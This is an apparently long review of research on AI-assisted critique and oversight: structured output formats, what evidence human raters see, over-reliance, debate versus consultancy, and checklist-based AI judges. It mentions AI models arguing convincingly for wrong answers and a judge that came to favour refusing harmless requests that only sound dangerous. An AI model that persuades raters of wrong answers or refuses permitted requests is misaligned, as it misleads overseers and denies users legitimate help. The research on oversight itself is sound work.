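The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% of the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. Even identical rates wouldn't show that the feedback had no effect on accuracy, because the rate would stay the same if the feedback led the conference to accept ten more good papers and ten fewer bad ones. Planting errors in some papers, with the authors' consent, would be a better test of accuracy.

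The feedback rules also affected what the system commented on. Before telling a reviewer that they had misunderstood the paper, the system had to quote the paper and be certain of the mistake. These rules should have prevented many false accusations, but the system rarely commented on misunderstandings as a result. Most of its suggestions asked reviewers to be more specific. Requiring evidence can therefore make individual comments more reliable but exclude many of those most relevant to accuracy.

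IARPA, the research agency behind CREATE, has funded work on similar comments for intelligence analysts. Its REASON programme (Rapid Explanation, Analysis and Sourcing Online) sought software that would read an analyst's draft, suggest overlooked evidence and comment on the reasoning. IARPA's *REASON* compares the software to a grammar checker. IARPA's *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis* (2023) says the agency planned to invest nearly four years in the work and warns that there is "no guarantee of success".

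An independent team was to test whether REASON helped analysts find valuable evidence, identify strengths and weaknesses in their reasoning and write better reports. The programme's page lists no results. According to the page, decision-makers will get more accurate reports, but the tests could measure accuracy only if they included some problems with known answers.

### Asking for a form and enforcing it

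Software often has to read a critique before a person does, for example to display each comment beside the right line. Developers therefore ask models to answer in a format such as JSON, which puts information in labelled fields. A critique might have separate fields for the line number, the problem and the fix.

Requiring an AI to write its critique in a strict format could harm the reasoning behind it. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that strict formats tended to make models worse at tasks that needed several steps of reasoning, but sometimes helped with classification, where a model picks from a fixed set of options. For instance, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash did much better at a medical diagnosis task when it had to answer in JSON. The researchers suspect the format helped by limiting the possible answers, much as a list of diagnoses helped medical students.

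Will Kurt of .txt disputed the harmful effects in a reply, *Say What You Mean*. Kurt has a commercial interest in the question, since .txt develops software for structured output, but later academic work supports part of the objection. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues argue in *Constrained Decoding* (2026) that many comparisons enforced a format but also changed the instructions and the expected output.

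A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens, and gives each possible next token a probability. To enforce a format, software removes the tokens that would break it and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 100%. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 60%, a wrong answer 20%, and wording that the format forbids 20%. Blocking the forbidden wording raises the correct answer to 0.6/0.8, or 75%, and the wrong answer to 25%.

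More generally, let *P* be the probability of the correct answer without enforcement. At each step, let *Z* be the total probability of the tokens that the format allows. Enforcement changes the probability of the correct answer to:

*P* / (*Z*₁ × *Z*₂ × … × *Z*ₙ)

Every *Z* is at most 1, so the result is at least *P*. The proof holds only if the format allows the correct answer and the model has done the same reasoning beforehand. It also counts a correct answer in an unreadable format as wrong, so some of the gain comes from making answers readable.

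Nguyen and colleagues tested this with eleven models that anyone can download. With the same instructions and output format, enforcing the format matched or improved accuracy. In one test, models had to join the last letters of several names. When Qwen3.5-9B reasoned freely and a second model then extracted its answer, enforcing the answer's form raised accuracy from 86.8% to 89.9%. When the model had to put its reasoning inside JSON, accuracy averaged 77%, but it varied greatly with the wording of the instructions. The older Qwen3-8B did better with its reasoning inside JSON, so this requirement doesn't always lower accuracy.

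*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) also measured the effect of requesting a format separately from the effect of enforcing it. In six open models, the request alone lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and enforcement lowered it by another 1.6. Three newer commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost little or no accuracy when asked for a format. But enforcing XML, another machine-readable format, reduced GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy in mathematics by 59 points. The model sometimes filled the answer field with a promise to solve the problem instead of a solution.

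A readable form can hide a wrong answer. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns that small models can produce wrong answers in a valid format. Software that checks only whether every field is complete would accept them.

### Changing the layout and nothing else

A JSON form often requires more than a free answer does. It might include a summary of the problem, a list of known values, and a check of every step. If accuracy falls, the extra work could be the cause.

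Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, asked for the same details in ordinary prose and in JSON. The table shows accuracy on 100 hard mathematics problems, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Brief request to think step by step | Detailed request, in prose | Same details, in JSON |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
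| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

The last two columns come closest to isolating the effect of layout on the model writing the answer. Layout made no real difference to Sonnet's results but greatly worsened Haiku's and GPT-4o-mini's. Much of Haiku's loss came from answers cut off by the length limit. GPT-4o-mini's loss remained when Fan made the limit four times as high, so the limit can't explain it.

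Haiku's result seems to contradict Lee and colleagues, who found no loss for the same model, but the forms were very different. Lee and colleagues' form required little more than the reasoning and an answer, while Fan's instructions for the JSON form ran to 1,774 characters. GPT-4o-mini did better when it could use any valid JSON (51%) than when it had to complete Fan's long form (34%). The number of required fields probably matters more than the use of JSON.

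Stronger models may also do worse with JSON when the problems are hard enough. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 96.2% of a set of competition problems with free text and 91.0% with JSON. The difference is only seven problems out of 133, so it is weaker evidence than the smaller models' large losses.

Layout could also affect how a reader judges a text. Lee and colleagues tested this by asking models to write in LaTeX, a system of formatting commands used for scientific papers. An AI judge scored the texts with the commands and again after the researchers had removed them. With Qwen3-32B, the request for LaTeX lowered the quality score by 6.8 points with the commands and by 7.8 without them, so the score fell because the model wrote worse text, not because of how the text looked.

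None of these experiments gave human reviewers the same critique in different layouts. Researchers could do that by showing one set of criticisms, including some false ones, to one group as notes on quoted lines, to another as a list and to a third as a paragraph. Reviewers would then accept or reject each piece of work. Because the criticisms would be the same, any difference in how accurately the groups judged the work would come from the layout.

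Developers who need a machine-readable critique can avoid much of the harm to reasoning by letting the model write freely first and converting the text afterwards. In Fan's tests, this recovered about 80% of Haiku's lost accuracy and 87% of GPT-4o-mini's. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026) found that letting a very small model draft freely first raised its score on school mathematics from 15% to 39%, counting only answers that were both correct and in valid JSON.

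Thakkar and colleagues took a similar approach in the ICLR trial. They found that a model couldn't reliably write good feedback and format it correctly in a single call, so they left the formatting to a separate final step. The extra step takes more computation and can introduce errors. When Tam and colleagues had models convert their free-form answers, most kept the same accuracy, but the small Llama 3 8B occasionally made a mistake in the conversion.

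## What should a human rater be shown: evidence, reasoning, a verdict or opposing arguments?

An AI assistant that checks a piece of work can show a human rater the sources it found, its reasoning about them, a verdict and a confidence score. Researchers who removed parts of such a display found that some parts make raters less accurate when the AI is wrong, even though raters can skip what they don't need. Whether those parts help on balance depends on how often the AI is right.

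### Ten versions of one display

The most detailed experiments use the 1,918 sentences by Gemini that Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave to human raters. The team also built an AI judge that splits a sentence into factual claims, searches the web, selects word-for-word quotations, reasons about each claim and decides whether the sentence is accurate. They ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the majority verdict, which was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual human raters.

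The AI's confidence was the share of its runs that agreed with the majority. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, while majority votes of human raters were right 71.3% of the time. Jain and colleagues wanted to know whether the AI could still help people judge these sentences.

The researchers divided online workers into ten groups, averaging 72 people each. One group worked unaided. Eight groups saw different parts of the AI's output, ranging from the search results alone to the quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence score together. The last group saw two full outputs supporting opposite verdicts. The displays included a warning that the information could be misleading.

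The table shows how often individual raters were right in five of the groups. The 45% figure isn't in the paper but follows from the other two numbers in its row.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
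| The same, with reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Two outputs with opposite verdicts | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

The display of quotations and search results was the only one that clearly made raters more accurate than they were unaided. The paper's main chart shows accuracy rising from 69.3% to 73.3%. Its appendix gives unaided accuracy as 67.3%, which fits the other figures better and would make the gain six percentage points. Raters with this display couldn't see the AI's verdict, but the display helped them when that verdict was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong.

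Adding the reasoning and verdict helped even more when the AI was right, but it reduced accuracy so much when the AI was wrong that the overall gain was small and not significant. A verdict shown with only a confidence score also made raters significantly less accurate when the AI was wrong. The ranking of the displays is less certain than it may look in the table, because the quotations were significantly better than only two alternatives: the verdict with a confidence score, and the two opposing outputs.

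The best display depends on how reliable the AI is. If the AI is right in a share *a* of cases, the table gives these expected accuracies:

- quotations: 79.3*a* + 64.0(1 − *a*)
- quotations, reasoning and verdict: 86*a* + 45(1 − *a*)

Raters are equally accurate with either display when the AI is right about 74% of the time. When it is right less often, they do better with the quotations alone, as they did on the 280 doubtful sentences. The AI was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences. If the effects were the same across that full set, raters would score 81% with the fuller display and 77% with the quotations alone, but accepting every AI verdict would score 87.7%. Showing the verdict therefore improves raters' accuracy most when the AI is usually right, which is also when raters have least to add.

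### Measuring over-reliance

Over-reliance means following an assistant when it is wrong, and so doing worse than without it. Measuring it requires a comparison with unaided raters, because hard cases can mislead both people and AI. In the DeepMind experiment, unaided raters were wrong about 38.5% of the sentences that the AI got wrong, without having seen its verdict. Counting every shared mistake as over-reliance would wrongly attribute errors like these to what raters were shown.

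*AI Knows Best?* (2025) found that when an AI's label for a tutoring problem was wrong, tutors who saw it were wrong 66% of the time and crowd workers 76%. Some of those mistakes would have happened without the AI. The better evidence of over-reliance is that people who saw no AI suggestions made significantly fewer mistakes on the same questions.

If people answer both before and after seeing the AI's answer, researchers can focus on the cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes two common measures: how often people switch to the AI's answer when it is right, and how often they keep their own right answer when the AI is wrong.

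Suppose a rater and an AI disagree about 50 cases, of which the AI is right about 30 and the rater about 20. With a plain display, the rater switches to the AI's answer in 15 of the 30 cases and keeps their own answer in 16 of the 20, ending with 31 right answers. With a more impressive display, the rater switches in 24 of the 30 and keeps their own answer in 10 of the 20, ending with 34. The rater gets more answers right only because they follow the AI more readily. Under the standard model of signal detection, they are equally good at telling right advice from wrong with either display. If the AI were right about only 20 of the 50 cases and the rater about 30, the same switching rates would give 34 right answers with the plain display and 31 with the impressive one.

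Richer displays often seem to change how often people follow an AI without helping them distinguish good advice from bad. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a preregistered experiment, found this pattern when it varied how detailed the AI's advice was and whether it came with an explanation in words. Participants overrode the advice in 30.5% of trials, and about two-thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. The quotations in the DeepMind experiment are encouraging because they helped with one kind of case without harming the other.

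### Sending people only the doubtful cases

Jain and colleagues used the AI's confidence to divide the work. They accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and gave the other 280 sentences to people. The AI was right about roughly 92% of the 1,638 sentences it kept. Overall accuracy was therefore:

(1,638 × 92% + 280 × accuracy of the human votes) / 1,918

Unaided majority votes were right 71.3% of the time, and combining them with the AI's ratings gave an overall accuracy of 89.3%. In a new round, raters also saw the quotations and search results. Their majority votes were right 84.5% of the time, and the combined accuracy reached 91.3%. Both combinations were significantly more accurate than the AI alone, at 87.7%. This is unusual, because people often fail to improve on the accuracy of an AI that outperforms them.

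The quotations probably don't account for all of the last two points. The unaided votes came from the first experiment, whereas people with some practice from taking part before could join the new round. Jain and colleagues also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the result, so the gain might be smaller on a new set.

A later wave of experiments supports this suspicion. By then, unaided raters judged 74.1% of the doubtful sentences correctly, up from 67.3%. With practice, they no longer clearly benefited from quotations, and overall accuracy with routing was 90.3% without quotations and 90.5% with them. But the full display, with a verdict and confidence score, still lowered raters' accuracy on the doubtful sentences, to 70.0%. An organisation that tests a display on new raters should therefore test it again once they have experience.

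Jain and colleagues also offered some raters a bonus worth an hour's pay if they got at least 80% of their ratings right. The bonus did not significantly improve overall accuracy, and people who saw the reasoning and verdict still over-relied on them. Incentives worked better in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), which reports five experiments with AI advice that was usually wrong. Access to the advice nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers, and without incentives it made people more confident and less accurate. Rewards for accuracy led them to rely on the AI less and override it more. Overriding the AI may be easier when most of its advice is wrong than when people have to find a few mistakes among many good answers.

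No display can help raters catch mistakes in sentences that are never routed to them. The AI made about 236 mistakes on the full set, and about 125 were in sentences it was confident about, which nobody checked. Routing works when low confidence is a good sign of error, but it will miss any fault the AI makes confidently and repeatedly.

### Why a fuller display can lower accuracy

In the DeepMind system, the quotations, reasoning and verdict all came from the same run, so they were bound to fit together. The reasoning was not independent support for the verdict, although it could look like it. The system showed raters the run that scored highest with a model trained on people's preferences, chosen from the runs that had reached the majority verdict. When that verdict was wrong, raters therefore saw the most appealing case available for it.

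Checking the details doesn't always help. Recchia and colleagues studied this in the second of two experiments in *Confirmation bias*. They recruited 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks, on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. Participants first gave a probability for each of two possible answers, then read an answer and explanation from GPT-4. They then spent about 20 minutes researching online before giving a final probability. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right, and its actual accuracy was 75%.

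Half of the participants also received structured guidance, a list of questions to research in order of priority. In one task, participants had to find the best Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." Those with guidance were advised to look up the two candidate words for crying first and leave subtler points of idiom until later. This was sensible because the two translations differed only in that word.

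| Group | Share of questions right |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4's answer and online research | 74% |
| The same, with structured guidance | 73% |
| Online research only (10 people) | 73% |
| Accepting every GPT-4 answer | 75% |

The guidance had no significant overall effect. Among the first 67 participants, those who received it did slightly worse, at 72% against 74%. That difference disappeared among the other 39, who had clearer instructions and earned $15 for each right answer. The guidance may have failed because it wasn't very good. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to help a non-expert. The guidance may also have distracted people from better ideas of their own. Two of the ten people who worked without AI were more accurate than all 106 participants in the main experiment, but ten people are too few to show that working without AI is better.

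In both main groups, people became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suspect that finding support for any of GPT-4's claims made people trust its conclusion more. Suppose, for example, that an explanation contains six claims, one of which is false and makes the conclusion wrong. Someone who checks three claims at random has a 50% chance of missing the false one and ending up with three confirmations of a wrong answer. Adding six true but unimportant claims to the explanation would raise that chance to 75%.

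Showing raters only the decisive claim and its source would avoid some of this, but someone has to know which claim is decisive. In this experiment, the same model that had made the mistakes wrote the guidance meant to identify that claim.

### Arguments for both answers

Raters might be less easily misled if they saw the case against the AI's answer as well as the case for it. Recchia and colleagues tested this in their other experiment, in which 192 online participants each answered four two-choice questions. All of them could question GPT-3.5 freely, but half first read two arguments it had written, one for each answer. When asked directly, the model answered three of each person's four questions correctly.

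People who read both arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who didn't, but the arguments did not significantly increase the gain from using the model. The model alone was right 75% of the time, more often than either group. When the model's direct answer was wrong, people who had read both arguments were more accurate than those who hadn't. This was the clearest benefit, but the researchers hadn't planned that analysis, so it needs replication.

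The two arguments worsened people's Brier score from 0.329 to 0.376. People who read them moved less towards the model's answer, which was usually right. For comparison, always putting 75% on the model's direct answer would score 0.375 if the researchers summed the squared errors over both options, as the size of the scores suggests. Seeing both sides seems to have made people warier of the model, which helps when the model is wrong but makes their judgements less accurate when it is right.

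Some people also found the right answer by questioning the model. In 72 conversations, the participant was right although the model's direct answer was wrong. In 40 of these, people caught the model contradicting itself, pieced together the answer from its replies, or both. In another 20, the model supported the right answer during the conversation. Catching contradictions is useful, but it won't work against a model that makes the same mistake every time.

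### Debate between AI systems

Debate extends the idea of showing both sides by having two AI systems defend opposing answers over several rounds. Each criticises the other's case, and a person or a weaker AI picks the winner. Debate is a structured form of critique because its rules set which side each system defends, the order in which they speak and for how long. Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018, hoping that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie. If so, training AI systems to win debates would encourage them to tell the truth.

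Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer and the rater can ask questions. The assigned answer is wrong half the time.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) first tested human debaters, mostly from New York University's debate team. They argued about science-fiction stories that they had read but the judges had not, and could show the judges short quotations. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, the researchers found no difference between debate and consultancy.

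A few months later, AI debaters did much better. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used similar stories and marked which quotations came from the text. It limited both formats to 900 words, so debate didn't win by giving people more to read. With AI judges, verdicts became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were. In a debate, an opponent can expose a misleading argument, whereas a consultant's argument goes unanswered unless the judge spots the problem.

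Two recent studies chose judges with differing prior beliefs and did not use a hidden story. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged factual claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, debated little-known scientific and technological developments. The table shows how often human judges chose the correct answer from two options.

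| Experiment | Before or without help | After consultancy | After debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 61% (consultancy), 63% (debate) | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | 51% (consultancy), 41% (debate) | 49% | 58% |

Debate beat consultancy by nine or ten percentage points each time. The result from Carro and colleagues is the weakest. The percentages imply that about 92 people judged a debate and 80 a consultancy, so a final gap of nine points could easily be due to chance. The debate group's improvement was statistically significant, but its final accuracy of 58% was not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The group also started below 50%, so some of its improvement might have come from people abandoning a wrong belief and guessing.

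The gains over no help were largest when judges couldn't read the story. Debaters in those experiments both criticised each other and revealed evidence that judges couldn't otherwise see. Carro and colleagues report that debate without hidden information did not consistently beat having judges answer directly in earlier work by Kenton and colleagues. This may help explain why opposing outputs didn't help in the DeepMind experiment, where raters could search the web themselves. That experiment's version of debate was also crude, with only one round, an AI that wasn't trained to argue for both sides, and a display containing twice as much text as any other.

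Combining several people's votes after a debate looks promising. In the study by Carro and colleagues, weighting votes by confidence raised the accuracy of small groups from 46% to 65%. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63% before the discussion and 62% after. Debate helped AI judges less reliably. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that was just short of statistical significance.

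### A consultant who is wrong half the time

Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of training on human approval, in which an AI learns to sound right whether or not it is. The adviser must argue for the wrong answer half of the time, so judges can't do well simply by trusting the adviser, just as they can't by trusting one particular debater.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that people who use AI often have to decide whether to accept one model's answer, much as in consultancy. But a deployed model normally argues for the answer it selects as best, which researchers call open consultancy, and a good model will be right far more than half of the time.

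Rahman and colleagues report enough detail to estimate how much this matters. Combining their results for judges who initially agreed and disagreed with the consultant, final accuracy was 84% when the consultant was right and 37% when the consultant was wrong. If the consultant is right in a share *q* of cases, overall accuracy should be about:

84*q* + 37(1 − *q*)

| How often the consultant is right | Expected accuracy with consultancy | Accuracy with debate |
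| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 60% | 70% |
| 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 75% | 72% | 70% |
| 90% | 79% | 70% |

Debate is therefore ten points more accurate than consultancy when the consultant is right half the time, about equally accurate when the consultant is right 70% of the time, and nine points less accurate when the consultant is right 90% of the time. The calculation assumes that people would respond to each argument the same way regardless of the consultant's record, and that better models would not make debate more accurate. Neither assumption is certain, but the example shows that the consultant's accuracy can determine whether debate looks better or worse.

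In a study by Recchia and colleagues, participants used an AI that was right 75% of the time. Opposing arguments helped them when the AI was wrong but gave no significant advantage overall. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a modern frontier model.

That doesn't make open consultancy a good form of oversight. Accepting whatever a good model recommends gives high accuracy but catches no mistakes, just like approving every answer unread. If the purpose is to catch serious errors, the 37% accuracy when the consultant is wrong may matter more than the average. Studies should report accuracy separately for when the AI is right and when it is wrong, so that readers can estimate accuracy for a model with a different error rate.

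### Committing to an answer first

Raters who see the AI's answer before forming their own may anchor on it. A simple remedy is to make them write down their own answer first. Researchers call such steps cognitive forcing functions because they make people stop and think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier evidence that these steps reduce over-reliance, for example when users must consider why an AI's suggestion could be wrong. But the most effective steps were often the ones people found most frustrating.

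In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) had 70 doctors work through cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Some consulted the AI from the start of each case, and others completed their own assessment first. Specialists scored the diagnoses, the supporting evidence and the proposed next steps. The AI-first group averaged 85% and the doctor-first group 82%, compared with 75% for doctors' answers before they consulted the AI. The three-point difference between the two groups was not significant, but the AI-first group scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points, on the final diagnosis and next steps alone.

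The AI scored about as well as the doctors who used it, or better, so anything that made them keep their own answers could easily have lowered their scores. Having doctors answer first might have helped more if the AI had been less accurate. This order may also have affected the AI. In the transcripts, it did not always appear to analyse the case independently after a doctor had entered an answer, despite instructions to do so. Hiding the person's answer from the AI until it has finished its own analysis would prevent this.

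People who write down an answer before seeing someone else's don't always stick to it. Participants in both experiments by Recchia and colleagues gave a probability before they saw the AI's answer, and in the second they still grew more confident in its mistakes. Judges in the COVID-19 study also answered first. When their first answer was right and a consultant argued against it, only 49% were still right at the end.

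In other tasks people hold on to their answers too firmly. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, reanalysed ten datasets on medical diagnosis, fake videos, online reviews and other subjects. When the AI correctly disagreed with a person's initial judgment, people adopted its answer only 34% of the time. When the AI was wrong and the person was right, people kept their answer 80% of the time. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that confidence contributes to this. People's odds of adopting the AI's answer fell by 42% with each extra point on a five-point confidence scale, after adjusting for whether the AI and the person were right. That result comes from only 27 people, but it suggests that asking for a first answer could make confident people harder to correct.

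Berger and colleagues propose having a person and an AI judge each case independently. If they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie, so nobody has to decide whether to trust advice. The table applies their average results to 100 cases and shows how many final answers are right among the cases where the first person and the AI disagreed.

| | Disagreements | Right when the first person sees the AI's advice | Right when a second person breaks the tie |
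| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI right | 21 | 7.1 | 14.9 |
| AI wrong | 13 | 10.4 | 6.1 |
| Total | 34 | 17.5 | 21.0 |

Across the ten datasets, the tie-breaking method was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than giving people advice. It also did better in 11 of 16 comparisons where the AI explained its judgments. Berger and colleagues calculated these results by recombining people's existing judgments, so the method still needs testing in a working organisation. The method required a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

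The advantage depends on the AI being right more often than not. When the AI was wrong, tie-breakers rejected its answer only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people who had seen its advice. The average figures imply that accepting the AI's answer in every disagreement would have given 21 right answers, the same number as the tie-breakers got. In about 10 of every 100 cases, the first person and the AI agreed on a wrong answer, which is accepted without further review under this method.

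## Are AI judges more accurate with a checklist than with one overall verdict?

Developers often replace human raters with an AI judge because it can score thousands of answers in the time a person takes to read a few. The judge can give each answer one overall verdict or work through a checklist of questions. Checklists barely helped the human code and journal reviewers described earlier, partly because some of them didn't know enough to answer the questions. AI judges have other weaknesses, such as favouring long or neatly formatted answers, and specific questions might keep them focused on the qualities that matter.

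### From yes-or-no answers to a score

In checklist judging, an AI judge answers yes-or-no questions about a piece of work, and the answers determine a score. Zhou and Tan (2026), in *AutoChecklist*, describe several ways for a model to write the questions. It can work from the task alone, compare good answers with bad ones, break an expert's broad criteria into smaller questions, or turn reviewers' past comments into general questions. The judge can then answer all the questions in one request or each in a separate request.

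The simplest score is the pass rate, which is the share of questions answered "yes". If the questions have different weights, the formula is:

score = total weight of the questions answered "yes" / total weight of all the questions

Suppose a user asks whether to clean a bathroom with a mixture of bleach and vinegar. Answer A recommends it in two friendly sentences. Answer B warns that the mixture gives off poisonous chlorine gas, but it is long and full of jargon. To pass every item on the checklist, an answer must address the question, be polite, use plain English, stay under 100 words, and warn about the gas. Answer A passes four of the five items, missing only the gas warning. Answer B passes three, failing on plain English and length.

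| Scoring rule | Answer A | Answer B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All questions count equally | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| The warning has a weight of 60 and the others 10 each | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| No warning means rejection; otherwise all count equally | Rejected | 0.6 |

With equal weights, the dangerous answer scores higher. Weighting the questions differently reverses the order, but Answer A still gets 0.4 for advice that could put someone in hospital. The warning outweighs the other four questions in every case only if its weight exceeds their combined weight.

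A veto is simpler, but it lets a single judgment decide the result. If the judge wrongly answers "no" 5% of the time, one veto question rejects 5% of sound answers. If all five questions carry a veto and the mistakes are independent, the checklist rejects 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, of sound answers. Vetoes therefore make sense only for the few faults that make the other questions irrelevant.

Some checklist questions also depend on others. If a legal answer applies the wrong statute, it deserves little credit for quoting that statute accurately. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of research on rubrics, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) warn that a plain weighted sum of scores ignores such dependencies and gives false credit.

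A Polish legal exam shows how large the resulting scoring errors can be. According to *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, an AI judge that had the exam committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis gave three AI-written rulings between 85 and 90 points out of 100. The committee had given them between 8 and 37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors. A veto would have prevented the high scores only if the judge had recognised those errors.

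### Eight judges with and without checklists

*Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) compared judging with a checklist to judging with one overall verdict, using GPT-4o and seven open models as judges. In one task, the judges chose the better of two answers in 885 pairs, some of which were written to mislead AI judges. In the other, they scored 250 answers from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared these scores with the rounded average of three experts' scores.

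GPT-4o wrote the checklists using six methods. Some produced shorter or longer lists, one asked for more specific questions, and another had the model criticise and rewrite its first attempt. Before giving a verdict, a judge either answered each question on a checklist or, if it had no checklist, explained its reasoning. The experiment therefore tested checklists mainly as a way to direct the judge's attention, rather than as a formula for combining its answers into a verdict.

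The researchers also tried using checklists selectively. They ran each judge ten times without a checklist and used the checklist only if the verdicts were inconsistent. For example, they might use it when the verdicts split 7 to 3 but not 9 to 1.

Checklists often helped judges choose between two answers. Six of the eight judges were least accurate without one. We would expect that for only about one judge if using no checklist were as good as each of the six checklist methods. Several judges, including GPT-4o, often did better with selective use, meaning a checklist for only some pairs, than with a checklist for every pair or for none. Selective use made a statistically significant difference in 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and checklist method. But Furuhashi and colleagues tried five inconsistency thresholds for selecting pairs, which gave selective use more chances to do better.

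Using a checklist only when the judge's verdicts are inconsistent doesn't necessarily save compute, because finding those cases means running the judge several times on each one. It also can't correct mistakes that the judge makes every time. Sending human raters only the cases an AI is unsure about has the same limitation.

On the scoring task, using checklists selectively made no significant difference in any of the 48 combinations. Every judge agreed with the experts most with one kind of checklist and least with another, so the choice of checklist seems to have mattered more than whether there was one. No method of writing the checklist questions was best for all judges.

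Disagreement among the experts may have hidden some improvement on this task. Their scores correlated at only 0.35 on the easier questions and 0.52 on the harder ones, whereas human raters had agreed on more than 90% of the pairs in the other task. If those are typical correlations between two experts, even a judge that gave the true scores would correlate with the average of three experts at only about 0.79 on the easier questions and 0.87 on the harder ones.

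### Replacing the verdict or adding to it

A more thorough kind of itemised judging replaces the overall verdict with a count of votes on individual questions. *SESSE* (Lee, Delgeanu and Youssef, 2026) tested a system that writes these questions from the judge's own mistakes. The judge first compares pairs of answers in the usual way, then writes questions based on the pairs it got wrong, such as which answer better refuses a harmful request. The system sorts the questions into 25 groups. For each new pair, the judge picks the relevant groups and votes on each question in them for one answer, the other or neither. The answer with more votes wins.

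The researchers compared this system, on 1,000 new pairs, with asking the same judge to reason and give one verdict. The table's accuracy figures exclude pairs on which the votes tied.

| Judge | One verdict | Many votes | Pairs with tied votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 69.8% | 66.3% | 21.3% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 88.0% | 82.0% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.5% | 93.3% | 3.5% |

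A single verdict was more accurate than the voting system for all three judges, although the difference was not significant for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Leaving out ties makes the voting system look more accurate. If a coin toss settled each tie, its disadvantage with Qwen would grow from 3.5 percentage points to about 6. The voting system also needed far more requests, about 282 per pair at its largest setting, though Gemini 2.5 Flash did just as well with far fewer questions.

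The overall figures hide two large changes in Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy, which rose from 75.9% to 91.5% on requests that an AI should refuse but fell by more than a quarter on harmless requests that only sound dangerous. The safety questions seem to have made the judge more likely to favour refusals, which may suit a developer who worries more about harmful answers than about unnecessary refusals. Lee and colleagues also value the record of votes, because a person can see which questions decided the result and check them.

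*Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models* (He, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) describes a second system, DualJudge, which keeps the overall score and adds an itemised one. The judge compares the criteria two at a time and rates how much more important one is than the other, on a scale from 1 to 9. The system turns these ratings into weights and uses them to calculate the itemised score for each answer. It then averages the two scores, giving the itemised score more influence when the ratings are consistent with each other. For example, if the judge rates accuracy as twice as important as clarity, and clarity as three times as important as style, it should rate accuracy as six times as important as style.

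The test used 620 pairs of answers, mostly about mathematics, programming and other subjects where the right choice isn't a matter of taste. The table shows the judges' accuracy when they scored answers from 1 to 10, with weights calculated by the simpler of two methods.

| Judge | Direct score | Direct and itemised scores combined |
| --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-20b | 69.8% | 77.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 75.8% | 82.1% |
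| Qwen3.5-9B | 82.7% | 84.1% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 87.4% | 87.2% |

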